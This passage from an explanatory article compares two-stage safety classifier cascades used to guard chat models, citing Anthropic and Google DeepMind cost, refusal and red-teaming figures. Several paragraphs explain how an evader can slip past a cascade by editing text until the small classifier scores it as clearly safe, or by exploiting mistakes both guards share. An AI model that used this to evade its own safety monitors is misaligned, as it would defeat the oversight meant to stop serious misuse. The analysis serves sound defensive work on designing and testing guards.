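The formula assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. If the larger guard repeated every mistake of the small one, Λ_2 would be 1 and the result would be the 1% in the middle row. Real guards fall between these extremes. The small classifier has already flagged the harmless messages that reach the larger guard, so they will often be harder than average for both stages to classify.

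### What developers report about their cascades

Anthropic's earlier system ran its classifiers on all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's researchers then tried a single large classifier that read prompts and responses together. It was harder to evade but cost about 50% more than the earlier system.

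Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage language model about a third of the size of the second-stage model, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Together with other improvements, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, although a more efficient second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of three.

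The production version therefore uses a probe for the first stage, which takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier and flags 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1%.

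The cascade, which uses less compute than the single classifier, doesn't seem to have made evasion much easier. People Anthropic invited to attack the first cascade found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the 2 found in 226,000 queries for the single classifier. These numbers are too small for a close comparison, though, and the weaknesses in the cascade took less time to find on average. Experts outside the main programme also found methods that worked across many questions, using automated tools and considerable effort. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the production version, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

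Google DeepMind uses a slightly different rule for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, τ_1 and τ_2. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ_1 and treats it as harmful if the score is at or above τ_2. A large language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. One version of the cascade beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost.

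Both companies' systems guard against a narrow range of serious misuse, and their probes depend on access to the chat model's internal vectors. An operator who puts a separate encoder in front of a larger guard may see a smaller benefit. When Minko and colleagues did this with a multilingual set of prompts, the encoder alone had an F1 score of 0.66. Passing 43% of the prompts to the larger guard raised the score to 0.77, and passing 62% raised it to 0.81. The larger guard alone scored 0.86. The 0.81 cascade used the encoder's label only when its confidence was at least 99%, so some of the encoder's mistakes must have been made with at least that much confidence.

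### Why shared weaknesses limit the gain

Widening the range of scores treated as doubtful sends more cases to the larger guard. This takes more compute but should reduce misses. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), however, tripling the width of this range barely changed F1 on four of five tasks. A wider range helps only if it includes mistakes that the next stage can correct.

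A cascade should work well against early attacks such as TextFooler, because their finished texts usually score just across the threshold, and the cascade would treat such scores as doubtful and send the texts to the larger guard. To avoid the larger guard, an evader has to keep editing until the small classifier scores the text as clearly safe. This takes more edits and queries, and the extra edits may damage the message. But someone who has downloaded the small classifier can still do it without much difficulty.

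The larger guard may also miss attacks in the messages it does receive. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage filters for web traffic, points out that the larger guard still has to recognise the attack from the same text.

Suppose an evader edits 100 unsafe messages so that a small classifier would pass all of them at its normal threshold. In a cascade, the small classifier uses a lower threshold and sends 60 of them to a larger guard. The other 40 never reach the larger guard, so improving it can't stop them. The cascade stops 54 of the 100 if the larger guard catches 90% of what it receives, but only 18 if the same edits also work against the larger guard and reduce its catch rate to 30%.

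Two guards will probably share some mistakes. Typos caused errors in guards of several families and sizes, and developers often train their guards on the same public data, as Na did by training LeanGuard on GuardReasoner's examples. *Agentic Security* describes the extreme case, where using the same model for both stages with different instructions adds delay but hardly any protection. But Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signs of harm, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. An operator choosing a second stage should therefore test both guards on the same edited messages, because a guard that scores slightly lower overall but makes different mistakes could be the better choice.

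Even a well-chosen pair of classifiers won't stop an attacker who adapts to it. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods, including the cascade, do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.
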